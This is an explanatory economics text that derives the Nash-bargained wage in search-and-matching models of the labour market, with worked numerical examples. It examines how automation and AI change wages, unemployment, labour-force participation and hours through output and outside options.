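# Nash-bargained wages and labour supply in search models of automation

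## What a wage bargain is in a labour market with search

In search models of the labour market, workers and firms need time and money to find each other, so unemployed people and unfilled jobs exist at the same time. When a worker and a firm meet, they can usually both gain from working together, and they have to agree on how to divide that gain. In most of these models, they divide it according to a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, and the resulting wage is called the Nash-bargained wage. Economists developed these models to explain unemployment, and some now use them to study robots and artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine that can do a worker's job changes both the gain to be divided and what each side could get by walking away.

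The framework is named after Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010), written for that award, sets out the benchmark version. In his published prize lecture, Pissarides (2011) recalls that his 1979 model had unemployment and vacancies but no theory of wages. In the early 1980s all three economists independently began to treat the wage as the division of a "cake", and Pissarides derived a wage equation almost identical to Diamond's. Diamond and Mortensen had assumed a fixed number of jobs, so Pissarides turned to how many jobs firms create.

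### Why a meeting leaves something to divide

In a labour market without frictions, the wage adjusts until supply equals demand. A worker who leaves a job finds an equivalent one immediately, and the firm replaces her just as fast. Neither loses anything by parting, so they have nothing to bargain over.

In a labour market with search, if a worker and a firm part, the worker has to look for another job and the firm has to pay to recruit again. Neither recovers what they put into the first search. In their textbook chapter *Frictional labor markets*, Mukoyama and Şahin describe this as a bilateral monopoly, because for the moment the firm has only one possible seller of labour and the worker has only one possible buyer.

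Suppose the job produces output of 1 a year, and the worker's benefits, leisure and home production while out of work are worth 0.319 a year. If she had no prospect of another job, any wage between 0.319 and 1 would leave both sides better off than if they parted. But she can keep searching, so the lowest wage she accepts (her reservation wage) is well above 0.319. There is still a range of wages that benefits both sides, because further search takes time.

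Search alone does not determine the wage within that range, and the result depends heavily on the rule used to set it. Diamond showed in 1971 that if sellers commit to prices before they meet buyers, even a tiny search cost raises every price to the monopoly level. Identical buyers all have the same highest price they will accept rather than keep searching, so every seller charges it. With all prices equal, buyers gain nothing by searching further, so no seller has to cut its price. The labour market counterpart is a firm that posts a take-it-or-leave-it wage and pays only the reservation wage.

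Bargaining is an assumption about how wages are set, and the rest of the search framework works without it. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a model in which AI systems apply for jobs in competition with people, keeps that framework but replaces bargaining with fixed wages.

### How workers and jobs meet

The matching function m(u, v) gives the number of new matches per period from unemployment u and vacancies v, both measured per member of the labour force. It summarises advertisements, applications, interviews and personal contacts in one relation. *Looking into the Black Box* (Petrongolo and Pissarides, 2001) compares it to the production function, which economists also use without describing what happens inside the factory.

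Most models assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both u and v doubles the number of matches. Job-finding and vacancy-filling rates then depend only on the ratio θ = v/u, called tightness. An unemployed worker finds a job at rate f = m(u, v)/u, which rises with tightness. A firm fills a vacancy at rate q = m(u, v)/v, which falls with tightness. The two rates satisfy f = θq.

A common form of the matching function is m = A·u^η·v^(1−η), where A measures the efficiency of matching and η is the elasticity of matches with respect to unemployment, so a 1% rise in unemployment raises matches by η%. In their survey, Petrongolo and Pissarides put the plausible range for η at 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.5, a 10% rise in tightness raises the job-finding rate by about 5% and lowers the rate at which vacancies are filled by about the same proportion. An extra unemployed worker also lowers every other searcher's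 chance of finding a job. The survey found good statistical support for this form but no convincing explanation of why it should hold, and its estimates come from data that end in the 1990s.

Jobs end at the separation rate λ. Unemployment is steady when the flow of people losing jobs, λ(1 − u), equals the flow finding them, f·u, which gives

u = λ/(λ + f).

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2025) gives US figures for these rates. About 28% of unemployed workers find a job within a month, which corresponds to a job-finding rate of f = 3.942 a year. With a separation rate of λ = 0.207 a year, the unemployment rate is λ/(λ + f) = 0.207/4.149, or 5%. Unemployment lasts 1/f, or about three months, on average, and a job lasts 1/λ, or just under five years.

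Assuming a steady state does little harm when studying ordinary shocks, because unemployment converges quickly. With the somewhat higher monthly rates that Mukoyama and Şahin use, unemployment that starts at 15% falls to 7.2% in six months, close to its long-run level of 7.0%. AI may be an exception, and Wang and Wong do not treat the present economy as a steady state of their model because the technology is so new.

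Because f depends on tightness, the steady-state formula also implies that unemployment is low when vacancies are plentiful. This downward-sloping relation is the Beveridge curve. A change in output per worker moves the economy along the curve, while a rise in the separation rate shifts the curve outward. Automation could do either, depending on whether it makes workers more productive or ends their jobs.

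### What each side has at stake

In a wage bargain, the worker and the firm each compare agreement with the alternative, and both outcomes affect their future income. The models therefore assign a present value to each situation a worker or a firm can be in. They treat this value like an asset whose yearly return, at discount rate r, equals current income plus the expected gain or loss from a change of situation.

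An unemployed worker receives z, the flow value of unemployment, and at rate f moves from the value of being unemployed, U, to the higher value of being employed, E:

rU = z + f(E − U).

An employed worker receives the wage w and at rate λ falls back into unemployment:

rE = w − λ(E − U).

A firm with a filled job, worth J, earns output y less the wage and at rate λ is left with a vacancy, worth V:

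rJ = y − w − λ(J − V).

A firm with a vacancy pays a cost κ per period to keep it open and at rate q fills it:

rV = −κ + q(J − V).

The number of vacancies follows from free entry. Pissarides compares a vacant job to an investment project that has not yet begun to pay. As long as a new vacancy is worth more than nothing, firms open more of them. The market tightens, each vacancy takes longer to fill, and entry stops when V = 0. Putting V = 0 into the two firm equations gives

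κ/q = J = (y − w)/(r + λ).

With free entry, firms post vacancies until the expected cost of a hire equals the discounted profit from the worker once hired. The expected cost is the cost per period of a vacancy times the average time it stays open. The wage must therefore stay below the worker's output, because the difference covers the cost of recruitment. A higher wage reduces the profit from a hire, so firms post fewer vacancies and the labour market becomes slacker.

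Bargaining gives a second relation between the wage and tightness, which slopes upward. In a tight market, the worker could soon find another job and the firm would struggle to find another worker, so the worker can negotiate a higher wage. This relation, called the wage curve, replaces the labour supply curve in the basic model. The equilibrium wage and tightness lie where the two relations cross.

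Shimer (2003) explains in *The Cyclical Behavior of Equilibrium Unemployment and Vacancies* that higher productivity leads firms to create more jobs, which shortens unemployment and strengthens workers' position in the bargain. Wages then absorb most of the productivity gain. A calculation of how technology affects wages leaves out this feedback if it holds the worker's alternatives fixed.

### Nash's rule and the unequal weight

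The joint surplus S is the worker's gain from the match plus the firm's gain:

S = (E − U) + (J − V).

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two people should expect to divide the gain from an agreement if both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. He set each person's satisfaction without an agreement at zero and looked for a rule that meets a few conditions, or axioms. The first is efficiency, which means that the two never settle on an outcome if another would leave both better off. The second is symmetry, which means that people in equal positions gain equally. The third is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if the two would choose a bargain from a large set, they would still choose it after some of the other options were removed. Nash also required that the units used to measure each person's satisfaction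 not affect the outcome, a condition textbooks now list as a fourth axiom.

The only rule that meets all of these conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains. The proof begins by rescaling the units so that the outcome with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available outcome can then give gains that add up to more than 2, since some mixture of the two outcomes would have a larger product. The available outcomes therefore all lie in a symmetric region whose best equal division is (1, 1). Efficiency and symmetry require choosing that point from the larger region, and independence of irrelevant alternatives then requires the same choice from the original set. If the two people can pay each other in money, and each values money in proportion to its amount, the rule gives them equal gains.

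For a worker and a firm, the doubtful axiom is symmetry. Braun, in *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, asks whether the two are really alike and then drops the assumption. The generalised rule chooses the wage that maximises

(E − U)^β · (J − V)^(1−β),

where β, between 0 and 1, is the worker's bargaining weight. When both sides value money in proportion to its amount, as they do in the benchmark model, the worker's gain is βS and the firm's is (1 − β)S. At β = 1/2 this is Nash's original solution. At β = 0 the worker gets no more than unemployment is worth. Translating the split into a wage takes a few more lines of algebra: the answer is an average of output and the reservation wage, with weights β and 1 − β.

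Nash's axioms do not explain where an unequal weight comes from. One account, in the version Braun presents, models the negotiation as alternating offers, with some chance after each refusal that talks collapse and both sides get nothing. With a 10% chance of collapse, whoever makes the first offer gets about 53% of the total, and this advantage vanishes as the chance approaches zero. If one side is more patient than the other, however, the split remains unequal even when offers follow each other almost instantly. β can therefore be interpreted in terms of patience, but this does not establish what value to use for a real labour market.

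Authors use "bargaining power" both for β and for the strength of a side's alternatives, which can mislead readers. Leduc and Liu (2024) argue that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining power. The threat works through the firm's outside option, meaning what the firm gets by walking away, so wages can fall even if β doesn't change. Most search models use the outside options U and V as the threat points, which are the no-agreement payoffs in Nash's formula, although outside options and threat points can differ.

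### Where automation and labour supply come in

Automation can affect the wage bargain by changing output. In Wang and Wong's model, workers produce more as AI becomes more capable. If the worker's and firm's alternatives stay the same, this increases the surplus they bargain over.

Automation can also enter the wage bargain through the firm's outside option. If talks fail, a firm that can produce with a machine gets the replacement value R, the present value of producing without the worker, instead of an idle job. A better outside option for the firm lowers the wage, but its effect on jobs is less obvious. Leduc and Liu find in *Robots or Workers?*, an earlier version of their work, that the option to automate also makes a vacancy more valuable, which gives firms more reason to create one.

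The remaining route is the worker's outside option. Automation elsewhere in the economy can change how quickly she would find another job, what that job would pay, or how much she values time out of work. If wages were bargained, AI applicants like those in *Displacement Is Endogenous* would affect them through this route, since competition for vacancies lowers a person's job-finding rate. A single technology can act through all three routes at once, and it may raise the wage through some while lowering it through others.

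The benchmark model has very little labour supply. The labour force is fixed, the unemployed do not choose how hard to search, and each job employs one worker for a set amount of time. Adding labour supply can mean letting people choose whether to take part in the labour market, how many hours to work, or which occupation to enter. The last sense is the relevant one for Althoff and Reichardt (2026), who model how AI changes the occupations in which workers have an advantage. These choices respond to different things. The value of unemployment U matters most directly to someone deciding whether to look for work, while a person already in a job chooses hours by weighing extra pay against lost leisure.

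### Symbols and baseline numbers

Papers in this field use the same letters for different things. In Wang and Wong, θ is the firm's share of the surplus, so the worker's weight is 1 − θ. Mukoyama and Şahin write γ for the worker's weight, β for the discount factor and λ for the job-finding probability. The table uses one notation, with baseline values from Wang and Wong and all rates per year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
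|---|---|---|
| y | Output of a filled job | 1 |
| w | Wage | set by the bargain |
| z | Flow value of unemployment | 0.319 |
| r | Discount rate | 0.049 |
| λ | Separation rate, for reasons other than automation | 0.207 |
| f | Job-finding rate | 3.942 |
| q | Rate at which a vacancy fills | depends on θ |
| u, v | Unemployment and vacancies, per member of the labour force | u = 0.05 |
| θ | Tightness, v/u | set by free entry |
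| κ | Cost of keeping a vacancy open | positive |
| η | Elasticity of matches with respect to unemployment | 0.5 |
| β | Worker's bargaining weight | 0.5 |
| U, E | Value of being unemployed, of being employed | – |
| V, J | Value of a vacancy, of a filled job | V = 0 under free entry |
| S | Joint surplus | – |
| R | Replacement value | 0 without automation |

The value of z is the least certain of these figures. Wang and Wong take unemployment benefits worth 0.24 and add about 0.08 for leisure that AI makes more enjoyable. They also try 0.54, because some earlier studies put the value of being out of work much closer to the wage.

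## Deriving the bargained wage

The four value equations, Nash's formula and free entry together determine the wage. The derivation first takes the job-finding rate f as given, which makes it easiest to see how a worker's prospects elsewhere affect her pay. It then lets firms choose how many vacancies to post, so f and the wage depend on each other.

### From the value equations to the split

Consider one worker and one firm who have just met and are discussing a wage w. The value of being employed satisfies rE = w − λ(E − U). Subtracting rU from both sides and collecting terms gives the worker's gain from the match:

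E − U = (w − rU)/(r + λ).

The firm's value equation, rJ = y − w − λ(J − V), gives its gain in the same way:

J − V = (y − w − rV)/(r + λ).

A single worker and firm are too small to affect the rest of the market, so both take U and V as given. The worker's gain is zero when w = rU, so rU is her reservation wage. An extra unit of wage raises her gain by 1/(r + λ) and lowers the firm's gain by the same amount. The wage therefore divides the joint surplus S without changing its size.

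The next step is to choose w to maximise the Nash product (E − U)^β · (J − V)^(1−β). It is easier to maximise its logarithm, which peaks at the same wage. Leaving out a constant, the logarithm is

β·ln(w − rU) + (1 − β)·ln(y − w − rV).

Setting the derivative with respect to w equal to zero gives

β/(w − rU) = (1 − β)/(y − w − rV).

The left side is the proportional increase in the worker's gain from a slightly higher wage, weighted by β. The right side is the proportional decrease in the firm's gain, weighted by 1 − β. Cross-multiplying and dividing by r + λ gives (1 − β)(E − U) = β(J − V), so the worker receives βS and the firm (1 − β)S. Solving the same condition for the wage gives

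w = β(y − rV) + (1 − β)rU.

Hornstein, Krusell and Violante (2005) reach this expression by a slightly different route in *Unemployment and Vacancy Fluctuations in the Matching Model*. Here rV is what the job would earn for the firm per year without this worker. Under free entry V = 0, so the wage is a weighted average of output and the reservation wage, w = βy + (1 − β)rU. The rest of this derivation uses V = 0.

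### Solving for the surplus and the wage

The formula is not yet a solution, because the reservation wage depends on what other firms pay. If all jobs are alike and every firm bargains in the same way, an unemployed worker who finds a job gains βS there. The value equation for unemployment then becomes

rU = z + βfS.

Adding the worker's gain to the firm's gives (r + λ)S = y − rU. Substituting for rU and solving for S gives

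S = (y − z)/(r + λ + βf).

The numerator is what the pair produces per year beyond what the worker has while out of work. The denominator converts this yearly amount into a present value. It includes the rate r at which the pair discounts later income and the rate λ at which the job ends. It also includes βf because a worker who takes this job gives up the chance to find another, which would arrive at rate f and give her a share β of its surplus. The surplus from any particular job is therefore smaller when other work is easier to find.

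To get from the surplus to the wage, Vernazza, in *Deriving the Wage Curve*, subtracts the value equation for unemployment from the one for employment. This gives the worker's gain in terms of z instead of rU:

E − U = (w − z)/(r + λ + f).

Since the worker's gain is also βS,

w = z + β(r + λ + f)S.

The wage is the flow value of unemployment, z, plus a premium. The premium must be large when f is large because the worker benefits from it only for as long as she would otherwise have been unemployed. If she would otherwise have found another job within three months, earning w instead of z benefits her for about three months, so the yearly difference between w and z must be large for her gain to have a present value of βS.

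### The baseline example

At the baseline values, with rates per year, the surplus is

S = (1 − 0.319)/(0.049 + 0.207 + 0.5 × 3.942) = 0.681/2.227 = 0.306.

The job yields 0.681 a year more than unemployment and lasts almost five years on average, but the surplus is worth only about five months of that difference because the worker has good prospects elsewhere. If she could never find another job, the surplus would be 0.681/0.256, or 2.66.

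The wage is

w = 0.319 + 0.5 × (0.049 + 0.207 + 3.942) × 0.306 = 0.961.

The reservation wage is z + βfS = 0.922. The bargained wage lies halfway between this and output, 0.039 from each. Each side's gain has a present value of 0.039/0.256 = 0.153, half the surplus.

The worker therefore receives 96% of output although her bargaining weight is only 0.5. The weight applies only to the surplus, and most of her pay is compensation for giving up the search for a similar job. With f = 0, the wage would be 0.66, halfway between z and y, so in this example the chance of finding other work raises her pay by 0.30 a year.

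### Why output matters so much more than z

Substituting the formula for S into the wage equation makes the wage a weighted average of y and z. If f stays the same, the weight on output is

β(r + λ + f)/(r + λ + βf) = 2.099/2.227 = 0.94,

and the weight on z is (1 − β)(r + λ)/(r + λ + βf) = 0.128/2.227 = 0.06. One unit more output in every job raises the wage by 0.94, and one unit more z raises it by 0.06.

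It may seem surprising that z counts for so little when the bargain gives the reservation wage a weight of one half. The reservation wage is itself an average of income in and out of work:

rU = [(r + λ)z + fw]/(r + λ + f).

At the baseline rates, z has a weight of 6% in this average and the wage in other jobs has a weight of 94%, because a worker who walks away from the bargain soon finds another job. A one-unit increase in z directly raises her reservation wage by 0.06 and her wage by half of that, or 0.03. Other workers' wages rise too, which improves her alternatives and raises her wage further. The total effect on the wage is just under 0.06.

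One more unit of output raises the wage directly by β, or 0.5. Because every firm then pays more, reservation wages rise, and the same feedback pushes wages up further, for a total increase of 0.94.

### Letting firms choose how many vacancies to post

So far f has been a fixed number. Free entry ties it to the wage, because firms post vacancies until the cost of a hire, κ/q, equals the firm's gain from one, (1 − β)S. Hence S = κ/[(1 − β)q]. Putting this into rU = z + βfS, and using f/q = θ, gives

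rU = z + [β/(1 − β)]κθ.

Substituting this into w = βy + (1 − β)rU produces the textbook form of the bargained wage:

w = (1 − β)z + β(y + κθ).

The product κθ equals κv/u, firms' spending on vacancies per unemployed worker. It is high when firms compete hard for few job seekers, and market tightness raises the worker's pay by her share of it. Plotted with θ on the horizontal axis, this equation is the wage curve. The next section explains how it takes the place of a labour supply curve.

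Tightness comes from setting the cost of a hire equal to the firm's share of the surplus:

κ/q = (1 − β)(y − z)/(r + λ + βf).

The left side rises with tightness and the right side falls, so the two are equal at only one level of tightness.

Wang and Wong use a vacancy cost of κ = 0.077 and set the efficiency of matching, A, to 1. With η = 0.5, the matching function gives f = √θ and q = 1/f, so the condition becomes

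0.077f = 0.3405/(0.256 + 0.5f).

This is a quadratic equation in f, and its positive solution is f = 2.73. Tightness is f², or 7.45. The figure looks high for vacancies per unemployed worker, but it depends on the units in which the choice A = 1 measures vacancies. A different choice would change θ and κ in opposite proportions and leave κθ at 0.573. The wage is

w = 0.5 × 0.319 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.573) = 0.946,

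and unemployment is 0.207/(0.207 + 2.73), or 7.1%.

Unemployment is higher than the baseline's initial 5% because Wang and Wong chose κ to produce f = 3.942 in their full model, which already includes AI. A match in that model has a larger surplus, 0.609 per unit of output at the start, so firms post more vacancies at a given cost. In the basic model without AI, κ would have to be about 0.039 to give f = 3.942. Moving a vacancy cost from one model to another can change unemployment by two percentage points before any automation takes place.

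Free entry also weakens the effect of z on the wage. Raising z to Wang and Wong's value of 0.54 raises the wage only from 0.946 to 0.957, but it raises unemployment from 7.1% to 8.6%. A higher z shrinks the surplus, so firms post fewer vacancies and f falls. The fall in f cancels about 40% of the wage gain that the higher z would bring if f stayed the same.

Hornstein and colleagues also consider the limit in which search frictions vanish. As κ approaches zero, firms post more vacancies, workers find jobs almost immediately and the surplus from each match shrinks to zero. The wage then approaches y, the competitive wage when firms can enter freely and workers are scarce.

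### How much of a productivity gain reaches the wage

The answer depends on how many jobs become more productive and on whether vacancies have time to respond.

If output rises in only one job, the worker's reservation wage does not change, because other firms pay what they did before. The wage equation w = βy + (1 − β)rU then implies that the wage in that job rises by β, or 0.5, for each additional unit of output.

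If output rises in every job but the job-finding rate f stays at 2.73, reservation wages also rise, and each unit of output adds 0.92 to the wage (compared with 0.94 when f was 3.942). If firms respond by posting more vacancies, workers' bargaining position improves further. A 10% rise in output, with z and κ unchanged, then raises the wage from 0.946 to 1.042, or by 0.96 per unit of output.

In *The Unemployment Volatility Puzzle*, Pissarides (2007) separates three channels in the wage equation. Higher productivity raises the wage directly through the sharing rule, and it can also change the worker's and the firm's reservation values. With free entry, the firm's reservation value stays at zero, so in the basic model any effect beyond the direct one comes through the worker's reservation value. In the 10% example, the direct effect accounts for a little over half of the wage increase.

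In a calibrated version of Pissarides's model, the same wage equation implies small pass-through from productivity to wages when comparing jobs at one moment, but large pass-through when comparing the whole economy at two moments. Productivity ranges from 0.893 to 1 across jobs, and wages range from 0.911 to 0.965. The wage range is half as wide as the productivity range, as β = 0.5 implies. But when the productivity of all jobs rises by 1%, the wage in new jobs rises by 0.99%.

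Mengano (2025), in *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power*, estimates the textbook wage equation by comparing firms within the same industry and year, so that they share the same labour market conditions. The estimates are 0.17 for listed manufacturing firms in the United States and 0.25 for manufacturing in France. In the model, these estimates correspond to β, the effect on pay when one firm becomes more productive and the market around it does not change. Workers in the model get a larger share of a gain that reaches every employer. Even with β = 0.17, the baseline rates give an economy-wide pass-through of about 0.77 before vacancies respond.

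The wage can rise by a slightly larger percentage than output. In the 10% example it rises by 10.1%, because the firm's margin, y − w, grows by less than 8%. Free entry requires the margin to cover the cost of hiring, and that cost rises only to the extent that vacancies take longer to fill in the tighter market. Pissarides gets a wage response just below proportional because he sets z at 71% of average output. This high z makes the initial surplus smaller, so the same rise in productivity expands it by a larger percentage.

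### When z and vacancy costs grow with output

The 10% example held z and κ fixed. Some models, including Wang and Wong's, instead let both grow in proportion to output. The table compares the possibilities, with f measured per year.

| Case | y | z | κ | f | Wage | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.0 | 0.319 | 0.077 | 2.73 | 0.946 | 7.1% |
| z and κ stay fixed | 1.1 | 0.319 | 0.077 | 2.94 | 1.042 | 6.6% |
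| Only z grows | 1.1 | 0.351 | 0.077 | 2.87 | 1.043 | 6.7% |
| Only κ grows | 1.1 | 0.319 | 0.085 | 2.79 | 1.039 | 6.9% |
| z and κ both grow | 1.1 | 0.351 | 0.085 | 2.73 | 1.041 | 7.1% |

After the change, the wage is nearly the same in all four cases, but unemployment differs. When z and κ both grow by 10%, unemployment does not change. In the free-entry condition, the cost of a hire rises by 10%, and so does the firm's share of the surplus, because y − z has grown by 10%. The old level of tightness therefore still satisfies the condition, and firms have no reason to post more vacancies. Every term in the wage equation also grows by 10%, so the wage rises in proportion to output.

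Hornstein and colleagues derive a formula for small changes of this kind. In the notation used here, and with %Δ for a percentage change, tightness responds by

%Δθ = [(r + λ + βf)/(η(r + λ) + βf)] × [y·%Δy/(y − z) − z·%Δz/(y − z) − %Δκ].

At the values in the first row of the table, the percentage change in tightness is 1.09 × (1.47·%Δy − 0.47·%Δz − %Δκ). A 1% rise in output alone raises tightness by 1.6%. If y, z and κ all grow by 1%, the terms in brackets add up to zero and tightness does not change.

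The vacancy cost has about twice the effect of z here, although discussions of scaling usually concentrate on z. Once z is more than half of output, z has the larger effect. The formula also shows why the level of z matters so much for jobs when z does not grow. If the surplus is small to start with, a small rise in output increases it by a large percentage. The factor y/(y − z) is 1.47 at the baseline, 2.17 at z = 0.54 and 20 at z = 0.95.

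Over decades, it is more reasonable to let z and the vacancy cost κ grow with output than to hold them fixed. Recruitment takes people's time, which becomes more expensive as wages rise, and what people consider an acceptable income out of work probably rises too. If output doubled while z and κ stayed fixed, unemployment in the example would fall from 7.1% to 4.5%, and repeated doublings over a century of growth would drive it towards zero. Mukoyama and Şahin find no apparent long-run trend in US unemployment since the Second World War, although output per worker grew several times over in that period.

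Over a few years, the case for letting z move with output is less clear. In his Nobel lecture, Pissarides argues that what people get from time at home, such as childcare or extra sleep, does not fall in a recession, so the bargained wage falls by less than output. Chodorow-Reich and Karabarbounis (2013), in *The Cyclicality of the Opportunity Cost of Employment*, measured the value of not working from data on benefits, consumption, hours and taxes. They found that it rises and falls with the business cycle, and that this makes unemployment move much less in many leading models than in the data. Their evidence favours letting z move with output even in the short run, although a boom and a wave of automation might affect z differently.

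Scaling makes unemployment independent of the level of output, but continuing growth still lowers it slightly. If output, z and κ all grow at rate g, future profits are worth more today, and r − g replaces r in the surplus formula. With growth of 2% a year, unemployment in the example falls from 7.05% to 7.01%. In Wang and Wong's counterfactual, productivity growth from computers lowers unemployment by 0.16 percentage points. In a model with this scaling, a large effect of AI on unemployment has to come from something other than higher output per worker, such as the option to replace people.

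The variables in the table also adjust at different speeds. Firms can post or withdraw vacancies immediately, so the wage and tightness jump to their new values as soon as productivity changes permanently. Unemployment adjusts over the next few months as people find jobs.

### Common mistakes

Holding tightness fixed while productivity changes is correct only if the change is confined to one firm or a small part of the market. The textbook equation makes this mistake easy because y and θ appear as separate terms. Raising y to 1.1 and leaving κθ at 0.573 gives a wage of 0.996, but the correct wage with z and κ fixed is 1.042. At the lower wage, the firm's margin would be 0.104, almost twice what it was. New vacancies would be very profitable, which contradicts the free entry used to derive the equation.

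**Confusing the two parties' weights.** Wang and Wong's weight belongs to the firm, while Mengano's belongs to the worker. At 0.5 a mix-up does no harm, and for that reason it can go unnoticed until someone changes the number. Entering Mengano's US estimate of 0.17 directly into Wang and Wong's equations would give workers 83% of the surplus. A quick test is to set the weight to zero in the wage equation. If the wage falls to z, the weight is the worker's, and if it rises to y, the weight is the firm's. (The test needs V = 0.)

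**Applying the linear split when workers are risk averse.** The rule E − U = βS depends on an extra unit of wage being worth as much to the worker as it costs the firm. If her utility from consumption is g(w), with each extra unit worth less than the one before, the first-order condition becomes

(1 − β)(E − U) = β·g′(w)·(J − V),

where g′(w) is the utility of one more unit of pay. The worker's gain is now in units of utility and the firm's in units of output, so adding them into a single surplus no longer makes sense. With logarithmic utility, no savings and the baseline values (f = 3.942), the wage is 0.938 instead of 0.961. The difference looks small, but it raises the firm's margin from 0.039 to 0.062, and the margin is what pays for vacancies. The worker accepts less because she has more to fear from a spell on 0.319 a year.

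Mukoyama and Şahin show one way to keep the linear rule when utility is not linear, by assuming that workers belong to large families whose members pool their income. Losing a job then does not reduce that worker's consumption. The family values a job by the income it brings in, so the bargain is again over money. The assumption is convenient for studying output and employment but much less suitable for studying what displaced workers lose, since their families fully insure them against unemployment.

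The linear rule can also fail when employed workers keep looking for better jobs. A higher wage then makes the worker less likely to leave, so a unit of extra pay costs the firm less than it gives the worker.

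## Adding labour supply: participation, hours and occupation

The basic model holds fixed whether people look for work, how long they work and which occupation they enter. Automation may change all three, and each affects the wage bargain differently.

### The wage curve in place of a supply curve

The wage curve, w = (1 − β)z + β(y + κθ), gives the wage a worker and a firm agree on at each level of market tightness, whereas a labour supply curve gives the number of people who want to work at each wage. In equilibrium the agreed wage must also satisfy the job-creation condition, w = y − (r + λ)κ/q, under which firms just cover their hiring costs. The wage that satisfies this condition falls as the market tightens, because vacancies then take longer to fill.

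The wage curve is much steeper than the job-creation condition. At a vacancy cost of 0.039, which produces the baseline job-finding rate, the wage curve rises from 0.66 when there are no vacancies to 0.961 in equilibrium. The job-creation condition falls only from 1 to 0.961 over the same range. Anything that shifts the wage curve, such as higher unemployment benefits, therefore changes tightness a lot and the wage very little.

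Neither equation contains the size of the labour force. If the labour force grew by 10%, firms would post 10% more vacancies, and the wage, tightness and the unemployment rate would stay the same. Extra workers lower the wage only if y depends on their number, for instance because the price of their output falls as they produce more.

Unlike a supply curve, the wage curve also depends on the bargaining assumption. Pissarides, drawing on work by Robert Hall, gives an alternative in which the wage follows what firms paid new hires in the past, which is also consistent with equilibrium.

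### Deciding whether to look for work

Suppose a person who stays out of the labour force enjoys a yearly value x, which covers leisure, home production such as childcare, and any payments she receives there. She looks for work if searching is worth more than this:

z + βfS > x.

The left side is the reservation wage, which is 0.922 at the baseline values. Someone whose time at home is worth 0.8 a year gives up 0.48 a year while she searches, but she still searches because finding a job takes about three months and the job lasts almost five years. If jobs were impossible to find, only people with x below 0.319 would search.

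Participation is sensitive to the job-finding rate, f. If f halves and output stays the same, the reservation wage, which is the participation threshold, falls from 0.922 to 0.860, and the wage falls from 0.961 to 0.930. With β = 0.5, the threshold falls twice as far as the wage, so wage data alone would understate the decline in the value of looking for work.

People who already have jobs respond more slowly. A worker with x = 0.9 would no longer search after this change, but her job still produces 1, which is more than her time at home is worth, so she and her employer both gain by continuing. When the job ends, she leaves the labour force without passing through unemployment. At the baseline separation rate, it takes more than three years for half the workers in her position to leave. The unemployment rate therefore does not capture all of the damage, and participation can keep falling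 for years after job finding stops getting worse.

Higher output raises the threshold but doesn't necessarily bring more people into the labour force. If y and z both grow by 10% and f stays the same, the reservation wage also grows by 10%. Participation then rises only if x grows by less than 10%. A technology that improves life at home, as AI does in Wang and Wong's model by making leisure more enjoyable, would also raise x.

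### Bargaining over hours

Let a job of h hours a year produce y(h), and let c(h) be the pay that would just compensate the worker for those hours. The wage w is still her total pay for the year. Because c(h) now appears separately, z and rU no longer include the value of leisure. If the two sides bargain over pay and hours together, they choose w and h to maximise

β·ln(w − c(h) − rU) + (1 − β)·ln(y(h) − w).

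The condition for w is the familiar one, β/(w − c(h) − rU) = (1 − β)/(y(h) − w). The condition for h is

β·c′(h)/(w − c(h) − rU) = (1 − β)·y′(h)/(y(h) − w).

Dividing the second condition by the first leaves

y′(h) = c′(h).

The left side is the marginal product of an hour. The right side is the worker's marginal rate of substitution, the extra pay that would exactly make up for working one more hour. If another hour produced 20 and the worker needed 15 to make up for it, the firm and worker could add the hour, raise her pay by 17 and both be better off. They keep adjusting hours until no such gain is left.

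Neither β nor the outside options appear in this condition, so they affect the worker's total earnings but not her hours, which depend only on the technology and her preferences. Del Rey, Naval and Silva (2022), in *Hours and wages*, derive the same result and show that a competitive market would produce the same hours at different pay. In their model, the firm pays a fixed cost to train a new worker, and a worker who fails to reach an agreement pays a fixed cost to go on searching. Both costs reduce the bargained wage, and the reduction per hour is largest when the working week is short. Hourly pay therefore rises with weekly hours up to about 45 and then falls, while in US data the peak is at about 50. This fit is limited evidence for the model, because Del Rey and colleagues choose two parameters to match pay at 30 and 65 hours. One of the resulting values implies that doubling a person's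 hours raises output by only 4%.

The outcome is different if the two sides agree on an hourly wage ω and the firm then sets the hours, an arrangement called the right to manage. The firm maximises y(h) − ωh by setting y′(h) = ω, so the worker's cost of an extra hour no longer enters the decision. Suppose that y(h) = h^0.8 and that full-time hours, which are efficient, equal 1. Marginal output at full-time hours is then 0.8, but the baseline wage is 0.961 per unit of time. At that wage, the firm would cut hours to 40% of the efficient level. If output were proportional to hours, the firm would gain from every additional hour and would want more hours than the worker does.

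A worker who expects the firm to respond in this way bargains differently. Taking the response into account changes the sharing rule to

(1 − β)(E − U) = β(J − V)·[1 + (ω − c′(h))·h′(ω)/h].

With diminishing returns, a higher hourly wage leads the firm to cut hours the worker would have liked to keep. The term in square brackets is then below 1, and the worker receives less than a share β of a surplus that is already smaller than it could be. In a model where firms set hours, the simple split E − U = βS would overstate her pay.

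Automation's effect on hours depends on how it changes the output of the last hour worked, rather than total output. A tool that makes every hour 10% more productive raises y′(h), and in Del Rey and colleagues' version this lengthens the working week by 5%. A tool that takes over the first part of the day's work might raise total output but leave the last hours adding little, so the worker and firm agree on a shorter week. Both results assume that the worker's cost of an hour does not change, which is unlikely if automation also makes her richer.

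### Why richer households ask for more

In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Leduc and Liu derive the cost of working from the choices of a household whose members pool their income. In their wider model, firms can automate unfilled jobs, but this derivation doesn't depend on automation. The household's utility in each period is ln C − χN, where C is consumption, N is the number of members who work and χ is the disutility of one more member working.

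When one more member takes a job, the household gains the wage w and loses unemployment benefits b. Because the slope of ln C is 1/C, this extra income adds (w − b)/C to utility, and the work itself subtracts χ. Multiplying by C converts the net gain into units of output:

w − b − χC.

The gain from working is w − z in the basic model and w − b − χC in the household version, so the same wage formulas apply with z = b + χC. Here b is benefits, χ is the disutility of work and C is consumption. A richer household gets less utility from each extra unit of income, so it needs more income to make up for the same effort.

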